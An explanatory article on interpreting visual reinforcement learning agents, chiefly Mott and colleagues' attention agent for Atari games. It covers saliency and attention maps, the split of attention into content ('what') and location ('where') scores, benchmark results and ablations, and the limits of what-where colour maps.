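# Separating where a visual reinforcement learning agent looks from what it looks at

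## What a heatmap of an agent's vision leaves unsaid

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. A visual agent learns from images, such as frames from a video game or a camera, and nobody tells it which parts of them matter. Researchers therefore often want to know which parts a trained agent relies on. A common way to find out is to lay a heatmap over the frame, bright where the agent's network uses the image and dark elsewhere.

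A heatmap of an agent's vision shows where the agent looks, but not why. The object at a bright spot may matter to the agent, or the location may matter regardless of what is there. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind built an agent whose computation has a separate term for each of these reasons, so each can have its own map, one for "what" and one for "where".

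### The agent and its network

The network inside a visual agent usually has two outputs. One is the policy, a probability for each action open to the agent at that moment (steer left, steer right, accelerate). The other is a value estimate, a single number that predicts how much reward lies ahead if the agent carries on as it is. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ as

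$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s\Big]$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less.

The policy picks the actions. During training, the learning algorithm uses the value estimate as a baseline to judge whether results were better or worse than expected. Methods that use both are called actor-critic methods, and the two outputs tend to share most of their computation. In the A3C algorithm of *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), one convolutional network typically feeds both, and only the output layers differ.

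Each layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The last layer outputs a coarse grid over the image, with a list of numbers, called a feature vector, in each cell. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) trained the Atari agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* on grayscale frames of 80 × 80 pixels. Four layers, each of which halves the height and width, reduce a frame to a 5 × 5 grid with 32 numbers per cell. Because the same filters run over the whole image, a car produces much the same numbers wherever it appears. The numbers in a cell therefore mostly describe what is there, and the cell's position in the grid shows where it is. An ordinary agent then flattens the grid into one long list for the next layer, which mixes the two kinds of information.

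That next layer is often recurrent, so it carries a memory from frame to frame. The agent needs information from earlier frames because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Other agents instead take the last few frames, stacked together, as input.

Most of this research uses Atari 2600 games. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual test, in which one agent design, with the same settings for every game, has to learn 57 different games from only the pixels and the score. The games are also useful for interpreting agents because a frame typically holds a few distinct objects, and a person can tell at a glance which of them ought to matter.

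### Saliency maps

A saliency map scores each region of the input image by how much it matters to the model's output. Some methods compute these scores from derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. This takes little compute, but changing an image along the gradient tends to produce images that no game would ever show, and the resulting maps are often hard to read. Greydanus and colleagues instead blurred a patch of the image to remove a little information, then measured how the output changed. They blurred the patch rather than covering it with a gray square because a square adds edges and a color of its own, to which the network may respond.

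The procedure starts from the frame $I_t$ at time $t$ and a blurred copy $A(I_t)$ of the whole frame. A mask $M(i,j)$, which is a soft round spot centered on pixel $(i,j)$ with a standard deviation of five pixels, blends the two:

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j)$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. Close to $(i,j)$ the result is blurred, and further out it fades back into the original. If the ball in Pong sits at $(i,j)$, the network now receives a smear and has less to go on about the ball's position. The experimenter runs the network on both versions and compares the outputs:

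$$S_{\pi}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

$$S_{V^{\pi}}(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert V^{\pi}(I_{1:t}) - V^{\pi}(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2$$

Here $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame blurred, and $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, the raw scores that the network's last step turns into action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 256 blurs for an 80 × 80 frame. They then scale the grid of scores up to the size of the frame.

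Both scores are half a squared change, so they record the size of the change but not its direction. Suppose that blurring a spot lowers the logit for "left" by 0.6 and raises the logit for "right" by 0.4. The policy score is ½(0.36 + 0.16) = 0.26. If the blur had raised "left" by 0.6 and lowered "right" by 0.4, the score would be the same. The map therefore shows that the spot affects steering, but not in which direction. Because the policy score uses logits, a blur that raised all of them equally would also register on the map, even though the action probabilities would not change. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits because the maps came out sharper. Mott and colleagues, who borrowed the method, measured the change in the probabilities.

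These maps have revealed things about agents that watching them play did not. In one experiment, Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, in a pattern that encoded the move a strong expert agent would make, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents received random hint pixels. Both kinds of agent matched or beat human scores, and the experimenters could not tell them apart by their play, but their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested. The experimenters also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. Without saliency maps, 48.4% of the students judged the hint-reading agent to have the more robust strategy and 35.5% chose the control. After seeing the maps, 25.8% chose the hint-reading agent and 58.1% chose the control. Researchers dispute how faithfully such maps reflect an agent's reasoning, and Huber,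 Limmer and André (2021) tested the faithfulness of five versions of the method in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. But the method suits the hint-pixel experiment well, because the experimenters wanted to know which of two regions an agent used, and a heatmap is good at distinguishing regions. It is harder to learn from a heatmap why the agent uses a region.

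### Attention maps

Some networks contain a component that reads selectively from the grid of feature vectors, and an attention map is a record of that reading.

For each grid cell, the network holds two vectors: a key to match against and a value containing the information to pass on. (This "value" is unrelated to the value estimate above.) A third vector, the query, encodes what to look for at that moment. The network multiplies the query with each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products, which gives a high score where the two match. It then converts the scores into weights that sum to one over the grid and uses them to average the value vectors into a single answer. A cell with a weight of 0.9 supplies nine tenths of the answer. The grid of weights is the attention map. A query, its map and its answer make up an attention head, and a network can have several; the agent of Mott and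 colleagues has four.

Saliency maps and attention maps look alike but measure different things. A saliency map shows how changes to a frame affect the network's final output. Anyone who can feed altered frames to a network and read its outputs can make one for any architecture, though it takes many extra runs per frame. An attention map shows how much each cell contributed to the attention layer's output, which later layers may use heavily or hardly at all. It exists only if the designer built attention into the network, but it requires no extra runs because the network already computes it in order to act.

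A region can therefore be bright on one map and dim on the other, so the two are worth comparing. Mott and colleagues ran the blur test on their agent in Ms. Pac-Man. The policy saliency aligned with one attention head, and the value saliency aligned with another that attends to points further ahead along the maze's paths. *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks* (2023) also compares both kinds of map to check whether they highlight the same parts of the image.

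### One bright spot, two readings

In the Atari racing game Enduro, the player looks along a road that runs to the horizon and has to pass other cars without hitting them. Suppose a heatmap for an Enduro agent has a bright spot on the road just in front of the player's car, where there is a rival car.

When a heatmap highlights a rival car, the agent may be tracking the car, drawn by its appearance. Or the network may read that patch of road at every step, whatever is there. Mott and colleagues call a spot watched in this second way a trip-wire, because the agent acts when something crosses it. They report both behaviors in a single Enduro agent, where one attention head picks up cars at the horizon and follows them, while another stays on the road ahead of the player.

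The two readings predict different behavior once the rival car moves. If the agent is tracking the car and the car pulls over to the far left, the bright spot moves with it, and the steering still depends on the car. If the agent is watching the place, the spot stays on what is now empty road, and the rival stops affecting the steering until it returns to that patch. The readings also differ on unfamiliar objects. When a shape that the game has never shown appears in front of the player, an agent that watches the place may well swerve, while an agent that looks for cars is less likely to. Anyone predicting how the agent will cope with unfamiliar traffic needs to know which reading is correct, but the heatmap fits both.

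More footage is of limited help because the cars that matter in ordinary play are mostly the ones right ahead, so the object and its location usually appear together. The blur method adds another difficulty. Blurring a patch of plain gray road barely changes the image, so the output hardly changes and the saliency score falls to almost nothing, even if the network reads that patch at every step. An agent that monitors a fixed patch of road would therefore show high saliency there when a car is present and almost none when the road is clear, as would be expected of an agent that tracks cars. Mott and colleagues make the general criticism that saliency maps cannot reveal decisions based on something absent from the frame.

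An attention map has the advantage that it can stay bright over empty road, but this doesn't establish whether the agent is attending to a location or to a kind of object. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head that responds to cars has to put its weight somewhere even when there are none, and that could be the same stretch of road.

Researchers have drawn on their knowledge of Enduro to explain heatmaps of agents that play it. Greydanus and colleagues found that their agent, which never reached human level at the game, had its policy saliency on the distant mountains and not on the rival car it should have avoided. They suggest that the mountains served as an anchor for navigation. Wang and colleagues, using a derivative-based map of a different agent, also found brightness towards the horizon, which they attribute to new cars appearing there. The first explanation relies on an object,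 the mountains, and the second on a place, the area where cars appear. The agents and methods differ, and both explanations may be right, but the heatmaps alone are consistent with either explanation for either agent.

Researchers studying human vision made a similar distinction long before. In *Deictic codes for the embodiment of cognition*, Ballard, Hayhoe and colleagues (1997) separate location, in which a person knows what a thing looks like and searches the scene for it, from identification, in which the person knows where a thing is and works out what it is. The two are hard to separate in people as well because a target always occupies some location, as Bartsch, Donohue and colleagues (2018) point out in *Enhanced spatial focusing increases feature-based selection in unattended locations*. Selection by feature and selection by place therefore usually coincide unless an experimenter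 deliberately separates them.

The names "what" and "where" can be confusing. Mott and colleagues classify an attention head that searches for a car as "what", even though it locates the car, because the car's appearance determines where the head attends.

### Policy maps and value maps

Greydanus and colleagues also draw two maps for each frame. The policy map shows where losing information changes the agent's choice of action, and the value map shows where it changes the reward the agent predicts. These maps sort regions by the output they affect, so they differ from the "what" and "where" maps, though the two pairs are easy to confuse.

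Wang and colleagues draw a related pair of maps for Enduro, one for the value and one for the advantage, which is how much better or worse each action is than the policy's average in that state. On an open road, the value map is bright on the score and along the road, especially at the horizon, while the advantage map is nearly dark. When a car is immediately in front, the advantage map lights up too, because that is the only time the agent's steering makes much difference.

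The distinction between "what" and "where" concerns why a network reads from a region, which can't be inferred from the output that region affects. In Ms. Pac-Man, Mott and colleagues found that the value saliency of an ordinary agent without attention fell mostly on the score. This shows that the score affects the agent's value estimate, but not whether the network finds the score by its appearance ("what") or its position ("where"). In their Enduro example, the attention head that covers the score and the player's car relies mostly on "what", even though the score display never moves.

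Heatmap colors mean different things in different papers. Greydanus and colleagues generally show policy saliency in blue and value saliency in red, whereas Mott and colleagues use red for "what" and blue for "where". A red patch over a rival car can therefore mean either that the car affects the predicted reward or that the network picked out that spot by its content.

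## How the attention agent of Mott and colleagues works

Mott and colleagues divided their agent's network into a part that processes the image and a part that chooses the action. The second part receives information about the image only through four attention heads. The sizes and scores given here come from the June 2019 preprint. The conference version, published that December, describes the model in the same way.

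### From a frame to keys and values

At each time step the agent receives a color frame 210 pixels high and 160 pixels wide, with three numbers per pixel. The first of two convolutional layers slides 8 × 8 filters over the frame in steps of four pixels and produces 32 channels, meaning 32 numbers at each position. The second slides 4 × 4 filters over that result in steps of two and produces 64 channels. Together the layers shrink the frame about eightfold in each direction, to a grid of 27 rows and 20 columns. (The main text of the paper mentions three convolutional layers, but the appendix lists these two, and they are enough to produce a grid of that size.)

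The grid then passes through a convolutional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that learns which information to keep from one step to the next and which to overwrite. The convolutional kind holds a separate memory in each grid cell and updates it from that cell and its eight neighbors, so the numbers in a cell can reflect movement, such as a ball that was one cell higher a moment ago. The output has 128 numbers per cell.

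A cell's numbers depend on more than the 8 × 8 pixels beneath it. The filter sizes imply that they depend on a patch of the current frame up to 36 pixels across, and the memory widens that patch by one cell on every side for each step back in time. So a bright cell on an attention map means that the agent read a summary of the cell's surroundings and their recent past.

The network splits the 128 channels into 8 key channels and 120 value channels, then appends the same 64-channel spatial basis to both. Each cell therefore has a key of 72 numbers and a value of 184. The first 8 numbers of the key and the first 120 of the value change with the image, while the last 64 of each depend only on the cell's position in the grid.

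### From queries to an action

A second, ordinary LSTM with 256 units holds the agent's overall memory of the game. At time $t$, a small fully connected network $Q_\psi$ takes this LSTM's state from the previous step and turns it into 288 numbers, which make four queries of 72 numbers each:

$$q^1, \dots, q^4 = Q_{\psi}\big(s_{\text{LSTM}}(t-1)\big)$$

Each query has the same length as a key. For head $n$ and the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, the match between the two gives the score

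$$\tilde{A}^n_{i,j} = \sum_{l=1}^{72} q^n_l\, K_{i,j,l}$$

where $K_{i,j,l}$ is the $l$-th number of the cell's key. A softmax over all 540 cells converts the scores into the attention map:

$$A^n_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(\tilde{A}^n_{i,j})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(\tilde{A}^n_{i',j'})}$$

The exponential turns a modest lead in score into a large lead in weight, but a single cell must outweigh the other 539 combined to get most of the weight. If the other cells all score 0, a cell that scores 5 gets a weight of only about 0.22, while one that scores 10 gets about 0.98.

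The answer is the weighted sum of the values:

$$a^n_c = \sum_{i,j} A^n_{i,j}\, V_{i,j,c}$$

Here $c$ runs over the 184 value channels, so the answer is a list of 184 numbers regardless of the grid's size. Each of the four heads computes its answer with its own query, but they all use the same keys and values.

A two-layer network combines the four answers, the four queries, the previous action and the previous reward, and passes the result to the LSTM. Including the queries lets the same answer have different effects depending on which query produced it. Further small layers compute the policy and the value estimate from the LSTM's output. The LSTM's new state produces the queries for the next frame.

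### The spatial basis

A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a rival car in Enduro moves from the left side of the road to the right, and its key and value vectors move with it unchanged. Without the spatial basis, the head would add up the same terms and return the same answer. The LSTM would receive information that a car is present but not which side it is on, so the agent could not steer around it. Mott and colleagues point out that a convolutional network has only a limited ability to encode absolute position in its features, so they add the position explicitly.

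They encode it with waves of different lengths. One of the 64 channels, for example, has the value

$$S_{i,j,(u,v)} = \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi u i}{h}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi v j}{w}\right)$$

in row $i$ and column $j$, where $h = 27$ and $w = 20$ are the height and width of the grid. The frequencies $u$ and $v$ set how many half-waves fit between the top and bottom edges and between the left and right edges. Mott and colleagues use even functions (cosines) and odd functions (sines), four of each in each direction. Multiplying each of the eight vertical waves by each of the eight horizontal ones gives the 64 channels.

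In the channel with $u = v = 1$, the vertical cosine is 0.5 for a car a third of the way down the frame, in row 9. If the car is in column 4, on the left, the horizontal cosine is about 0.81 and the channel's value is 0.40, while in column 16, on the right, the value is −0.40. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the car passes this number on in its answer, and the number's sign shows which side the car is on.

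One channel is not enough when there are several cars. If there is a car in each of those two cells and both get equal weight, the channel averages to zero, the same as for a single car in the middle column, 10. The channel with $u = 1$ and $v = 2$ separates the two cases, since it averages about 0.15 for the pair and is −0.5 for the single car. With more frequencies, fewer arrangements produce the same answer.

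Because the keys contain the same 64 channels, position can also determine where a head attends. A query with 10 in the $u = v = 1$ channel and zeros everywhere else gives the left cell a score of about 4 and the right cell about −4. After the softmax, the left cell has more than 3,000 times the weight of the right one, whatever the frame contains. A query can instead match the 8 image-dependent key channels and ignore position, and the spatial channels of the answer then indicate where the match was found. Mott and colleagues give "find enemies in the top left corner" as an example of a query that mixes the two. The score is always the sum of a content part and a location part, so the two can be mapped separately.

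### The bottleneck

A typical agent with the same vision layers would flatten the grid and pass on all 27 × 20 × 128 = 69,120 numbers. The four answers contain 736 numbers in total. Only 480 of these come from the image features, and the other 256 are averaged position channels.

The averaging restricts the agent more than the small number of values in the answer does. If a head spread its weight evenly over the grid, a car that filled one cell would supply only 1/540 of the answer, and the road, sky and scenery would supply the rest. To get usable information about the car, the head has to concentrate its weight near the car. Mott and colleagues call the sum a "severe spatial bottleneck" for this reason. They expected that, during training, it would lead the agent to produce maps that pick out the information it needs.

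In frames from Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders, Mott and colleagues found that some heads put most of their weight on a small area while others spread it widely. A head that spreads its weight widely can still be informative, because the sum keeps the channels separate. If one value channel responds to ghosts and another to walls, the answer contains a separate average for each.

The bottleneck also makes the attention map informative about the agent's decisions. The LSTM receives information from the grid only through the attention heads, so a cell that gets almost no weight from any head has almost no direct influence on the action at that step. Its contents can still affect later actions, because the convolutional LSTM stores them and can pass them to neighboring cells.

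### Top-down queries

The attention is top-down because the queries depend on the LSTM's previous state and not on the current frame. The attention map still depends on the current frame, because the keys do. In Enduro, if a head's query already matches cars, its map can shift to a new car in the same frame that the car appears on the horizon. If all the queries match the road just ahead, the agent can't change them in response to the current frame until the next step.

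In self-attention, the form of attention that Transformer networks made common, the queries come from the same input as the keys and values. Each position in the input has its own query, so the output keeps the input's layout. Mott and colleagues instead use four queries for the whole image and compress the result into four answers.

Their design is closest to two earlier models: MAC, which answers questions about pictures, and Show, Attend and Tell, which writes captions for them. MAC's attention is guided by the question it receives, but a game supplies no question, so the agent has to learn to generate its own queries from its memory. Show, Attend and Tell works on a single still image. Unlike an agent playing Atari games, neither model has to track motion or store absolute positions.

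### Training and scores on 57 games

Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each of 57 Atari games. They used IMPALA, an actor-critic system in which many copies of the agent play the game and send records of their play to a central learner. Each agent held each action for four frames and saw only every fourth frame. The experimenters limited each reward to between −1 and 1 and set the discount factor to 0.99. Soft attention, in which every cell receives some weight, keeps the whole network differentiable, so the learner can adjust the queries, keys and values together by ordinary gradient descent.

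Mott and colleagues compared the agent with two baselines that have no attention. Both use a deeper convolutional network from IMPALA. The feedforward baseline computes its policy and value directly from that network's output, while the LSTM baseline inserts an LSTM with 256 units in between. Scores are human-normalized, so 0% corresponds to random play and 100% to a human reference score.

| Agent | Median | Mean | Games at 100% or more |
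|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 407.1% | 1649.0% | 42 |
| Feedforward baseline | 284.5% | 1479.5% | 44 |
| LSTM baseline | 45.0% | 1222.0% | 26 |

The medians and means are those Mott and colleagues report, and the last column is a count from their list of individual scores. The reported averages match that list only without a game on which all three agents scored about zero. With all 57 games, the medians are 401.1%, 275.0% and 26.2%, in the same order.

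Mott and colleagues describe their agent as competitive with the baselines, and the individual scores support that description better than a claim of superiority. The attention agent beat the feedforward baseline on 26 games, lost to it on 26 and tied on five. Its mean depends heavily on very high scores in five games (Asterix, Phoenix, Demon Attack, Star Gunner and Assault), which account for 43% of the total. DeepMind (2020) later criticized averages of this kind because they can fail to show how many games an agent plays well. The feedforward baseline played slightly more games well than the attention agent did.

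The comparison can't isolate the effect of attention, because the attention agent also has a shallower convolutional network and a memory in every grid cell. The LSTM baseline's median is also a poor guide to what memory alone can do, because training may have failed in many games. That baseline scored 6.4% in Ms. Pac-Man, 2.0% in Pong and 1.2% in Q\*bert, while the feedforward baseline, with the same convolutional network, scored 195.9%, 118.1% and 160.6%. Although later agents have scored higher than the attention agent, its scores show that an agent can play most of these games well through a very narrow channel.

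The attention agent failed badly at some games that the baselines could play:

| Game | Attention | Feedforward | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 2.1% | 151.9% | 216.2% |
| Chopper Command | 12.3% | 5885.2% | 8622.1% |
| Kangaroo | 0.6% | 178.9% | 174.1% |
| Tennis | 0.7% | 307.4% | 153.5% |

Mott and colleagues tuned their settings on six games, including Battle Zone, so settings tuned only on other games can't explain the Battle Zone result. In other games, including Freeway, Venture, Pitfall and Private Eye, all three agents scored below 4%.

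A reviewer for NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, asked how the agent could do so much worse than the baselines when it could always fall back on uniform attention. But uniform attention would be a poor fallback, because averaging all 540 cells destroys most of the local detail. The bottleneck could also make learning harder at the start. The agent learns from reward which information was useful, so it learns little if none of its heads was on the relevant object when the reward came. Another reviewer asked whether the attention maps indicated why the agent failed in games such as Chopper Command. That would have been a good test of whether the maps can help diagnose failures, but the preprint mostly analyzes maps from games the agent played well.

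Mott and colleagues also trained a single agent on all the games at once. It scored lower than the specialists on almost every game. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, it scored 26.4%, while the specialist scored 442.8%.

### Removing the top-down queries

To find out how much the top-down queries contribute, Mott and colleagues trained two modified agents on seven games. The fixed-query agent learns one set of queries during training, and these don't change with the LSTM's state. The key-norm agent has no queries, and each cell's weight depends on the length of its key vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Attention in both agents is bottom-up, meaning that only the vision layers, and not the LSTM, can change the attention weights from frame to frame.

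| Game | Top-down | Fixed query | Key norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3512.8% | 1798.1% | 2395.2% |

The top-down agent had a median of 541.1% and a mean of 975.5%, compared with 274.7% and 615.2% for the fixed-query agent and 274.5% and 561.0% for the key-norm agent. Mott and colleagues report a significant drop without top-down queries in six of the seven games, but their final scores show a drop in only five, because the three agents finished level in Enduro. The drops are large. The top-down agent scored more than four times as much as either of the others in Asteroids, and about twice as much in Ms. Pac-Man.

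Seaquest is the exception, which Mott and colleagues attribute to its enemies appearing in a very specific pattern that leaves little need for sequential decisions. This explanation fits the fixed-query agent's score of 1435.9%, but the key-norm agent, which also lacks top-down queries, scored only 49.4%. The top-down agent scored 28.2% in this experiment and 546.5% in the 57-game comparison. Either training on Seaquest gives very different results from run to run, or the two experiments differed in a way the paper does not explain. The length of training is also uncertain, because the main text gives 2 billion steps, the appendix gives 2 billion frames, and each step lasts four frames.

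A NeurIPS reviewer raised a more basic problem. The top-down queries carry information about the overall state of the game, and they also change over time. Without them, the agent loses both, so the experiment can't show which one produced the higher scores. The reviewer proposed another baseline that learns a separate attention map for each time step of an episode, regardless of what is happening in the game. If it did as well as the top-down agent, change over time would be enough to explain the higher scores. The meta-reviewer (NeurIPS, 2019) recommended acceptance and asked for some of the reviewer's suggested experiments to be added to the paper.

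The fixed-query agent's queries are constant, but its convolutional LSTM can still make different keys stand out at different times, so its attention maps change during a game. However, information from one side of the screen can't quickly affect attention on the other, because the agent's memory spreads only from cell to cell. The advantage therefore seems more likely to come from information about the whole game, although the seven-game experiment doesn't establish this.

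### Lovering's reimplementation

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Lovering, 2019) rebuilt the agent for a challenge to reproduce NeurIPS papers. The code follows the same sequence as the original. It splits the vision features into keys and values, computes queries from the LSTM's previous output, applies a separate softmax over the grid for each query, and takes a weighted sum. Its spatial basis differs in using only cosines, but these still give every cell a distinct code because the slowest one falls steadily from one edge of the grid to the other.

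Lovering reports no game scores, calls the project mostly an exercise in indexing tensors, and advises readers to look elsewhere for a modern implementation. The project shows that the paper describes the network well enough for someone else to implement it, but provides no independent evidence that a newly trained agent would reach similar scores or develop similar attention maps.

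## Splitting the attention map into a content part and a location part

In Mott and colleagues' agent, each attention score is the sum of a content score ("what"), from the image-dependent key channels, and a location score ("where"), from the spatial basis. Mott and colleagues compare the two scores in every cell and color the cell accordingly, which lets them describe one attention head as searching for cars and another as watching a stretch of road. The split is exact, but the colors are less reliable because they depend partly on a number that doesn't affect where a head attends.

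### One score, two sums

For a query $q$ and the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, the two scores are

$$\text{what}_{i,j} = \sum_{l=1}^{c_K} q_l\, K_{i,j,l} \qquad\qquad \text{where}_{i,j} = \sum_{l=1}^{c_S} q_{c_K+l}\, S_{i,j,l}$$

Here $K$ stands for the $c_K$ image-dependent key channels alone, and $S$ for the $c_S$ channels of the spatial basis. The softmax takes the exponential of the total score, and the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so the attention map is

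$$A_{i,j} = \frac{\exp(\text{what}_{i,j})\,\exp(\text{where}_{i,j})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(\text{what}_{i',j'})\,\exp(\text{where}_{i',j'})}$$

The two parts therefore multiply. Raising either a cell's content score or its location score by 1 multiplies its weight relative to every other cell by about 2.7, whatever the other score is. If a query is used to find enemies in the top left corner, the content factor is large on every enemy and the location factor is large throughout the corner, so both are large on an enemy in the corner.

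Suppose a grid has three cells, which contain a rival car, the road just ahead of the player and grass, in that order. The query matches cars, which gives content scores of 3, 0 and 0. It also matches the location of the second cell, which gives location scores of 0, 2 and 0. The totals are 3, 2 and 0, and their exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives attention weights of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The car gets most of the attention because of its content, and the road gets about a quarter because of its location.

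The score has only two parts because Mott and colleagues join the spatial basis to the keys. Many networks add a position vector to the content vector instead. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional DETR for Fast Training Convergence*, write out what happens then in DETR, a Transformer that detects objects in photographs. With a content query $c_q$, a position query $p_q$, a content key $c_k$ and a position key $p_k$, the score is

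$$(c_q + p_q)^{\top}(c_k + p_k) = c_q^{\top}c_k + c_q^{\top}p_k + p_q^{\top}c_k + p_q^{\top}p_k$$

The two middle terms match content against position, so they belong to neither the content part nor the location part. Meng and colleagues concatenate the vectors in their own detector, as Mott and colleagues do, which leaves only $c_q^{\top}c_k + p_q^{\top}p_k$. Rotary position embedding, which is common in language models, makes a split harder still because it rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, argue that this entangles content with position. Their replacement did far better on a diagnostic task that requires selecting by content alone or by position alone.

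*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates the keys of the language model GPT-2 as a position part plus a content part, so that each attention pattern becomes a position factor times a content factor. In the first layer, the position factor falls off slowly with distance in some heads, favors nearby words in others, and is about equal across all positions in others. This factorization is exact for the agent of Mott and colleagues, but it only separates channels, so the content score includes any location information in the image-dependent channels.

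### The what-where map

Mott and colleagues turn the two scores into a picture in a few steps. They subtract the location score from the content score and clip the difference so that it never goes above log 10 or below −log 10:

$$D_{i,j} = \max\big(-\log 10,\ \min(\log 10,\ \text{what}_{i,j} - \text{where}_{i,j})\big)$$

The logarithm is the natural one, so the limits are about ±2.30. At these limits, one exponential factor is ten times the other. Mott and colleagues clip because the scores often differ by very large amounts, and they consider such differences irrelevant after the softmax. They then multiply by the attention weight, so that only the cells that the head actually reads stand out:

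$$C_{i,j} = D_{i,j}\, A_{i,j}$$

Positive values of $C$ appear in red, for content, and negative values in blue, for location. Zero is white.

In the three-cell example, the difference in cell 1 is 3, which clipping reduces to 2.30. Multiplying by the weight of 0.705 gives +1.62, a strong red. The difference in cell 2 is −2, and multiplying by the weight of 0.259 gives −0.52, a paler blue. Cell 3 is white.

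The result is a single signed map of the difference between the content and location scores. Neither score can be recovered from it, because scores of 3 and 1 give the same difference as scores of 12 and 10.

White is also ambiguous, because $C$ is close to zero both where "what" and "where" balance, which is the explanation Mott and colleagues give, and where the attention weight is close to zero. If a head puts all its weight on a cell where the two scores are equal, that cell is as white as the ones the head ignores. A reader needs the plain attention map next to the what-where map to tell the two cases apart.

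Heads that spread their attention widely are hard to read for a similar reason. If a head divides its weight evenly among 20 cells, each has a weight of 0.05, and $C$ can't exceed 0.12 in any of them. On a color scale that runs from −2.30 to 2.30, the whole map would look almost white, even if content alone had determined which cells the head attended to.

### Choosing a place and reading it

A what-where map shows how a head selects cells, but not which part of the answer the agent then uses. The value vectors have content and location channels too, so every answer contains both kinds of information, however the head chose its cells.

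Mott and colleagues suggest that a query can work in two modes. The network can locate an enemy by selecting on content alone and reading the enemy's position from the location channels of the answer. It can also identify what is at a certain place by selecting on location alone and reading the content channels.

The colors reflect only the selection, so a query that serves to find out *where* the enemy is appears as red, for "what". Selection and readout can also combine in other ways:

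| | Agent uses the content channels of the answer | Agent uses the location channels of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Head selects by content (red) | What state is the ghost in? | Where is the ghost? |
| Head selects by location (blue) | What is on this patch of road? | Little new, because the query already specified the place |

In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, ghosts change color and become edible for a while after the player eats a power pellet. A head that finds a ghost by its appearance might supply the ghost's position, its state or both, and the map would be equally red in all three cases.

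The answer doesn't show how the head chose its cells, either. Suppose one head tracks a rival car and another attends to the road ahead, and the car is now on that patch of road. If both heads have the same attention map, they return the same answer, because all heads share the same values. The difference matters once the car moves away. Until then, the later layers can tell the two cases apart only because they also receive the queries.

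Finding out what a head passes on requires examining the values and the layers that use them. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) does this for language models. It scores each position in the text by multiplying the attention weight by a measure of how far the information read there points towards the model's answer. If a head reads the same thing at every position, the method gives the same result as scoring by attention alone. This can't happen in Mott and colleagues' agent, because the spatial basis makes the values differ from cell to cell.

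### A constant that changes the colors

*Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) states as a theorem that softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number to every score multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. The what-where map lacks this invariance because it compares the content score in a cell directly with the location score there.

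If every location score in the three-cell example rises by 5, the attention stays the same but the colors change:

| | Cell 1 (car) | Cell 2 (road ahead) | Cell 3 (grass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content score | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Location score | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Color value | +1.62 (red) | −0.52 (blue) | 0 (white) |
| Location score after adding 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
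| Attention weight after adding 5 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Color value after adding 5 | −1.41 (blue) | −0.60 (blue) | −0.08 (faint blue) |

Cell 1 turns from strong red to strong blue, but the head still attends to it because of the car, since its location score is 2 lower than cell 2's in both versions. If the location score were 7 in all three cells, location would have no influence on the choice, but the entire map would be blue.

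Such a constant could enter the location score through a channel of the spatial basis that has the same value in every cell. The cosine formula gives such a channel if both frequencies are zero, since the cosine of zero is 1. A query with an entry of 5 for that channel would add 5 to every location score. Mott and colleagues use four even frequencies but don't say whether zero is one of them. A key channel that settled at one value across the image would likewise add a constant to the content score.

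A channel that varies over the grid can also raise the average location score. If the sine channels have the same form as the cosine ones, the channel that multiplies the two slowest sines is never negative and averages about 0.4 over the grid. A query with an entry of 10 for this channel would favor the center of the frame, but it would also raise the location scores by about 4 on average. The overall level of each score map therefore depends on which channels the query uses.

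Training can't determine the constant through the attention map, because changing the constant doesn't change the map. In this agent the later layers also receive the query, so they could respond to its entry for a constant channel. But if that entry were 5 higher in every frame, the next layer could cancel the difference with its bias, a fixed number that a layer adds to its result. Two agents could therefore have identical attention maps and take the same actions in every frame, even though one had red what-where maps and the other had blue ones.

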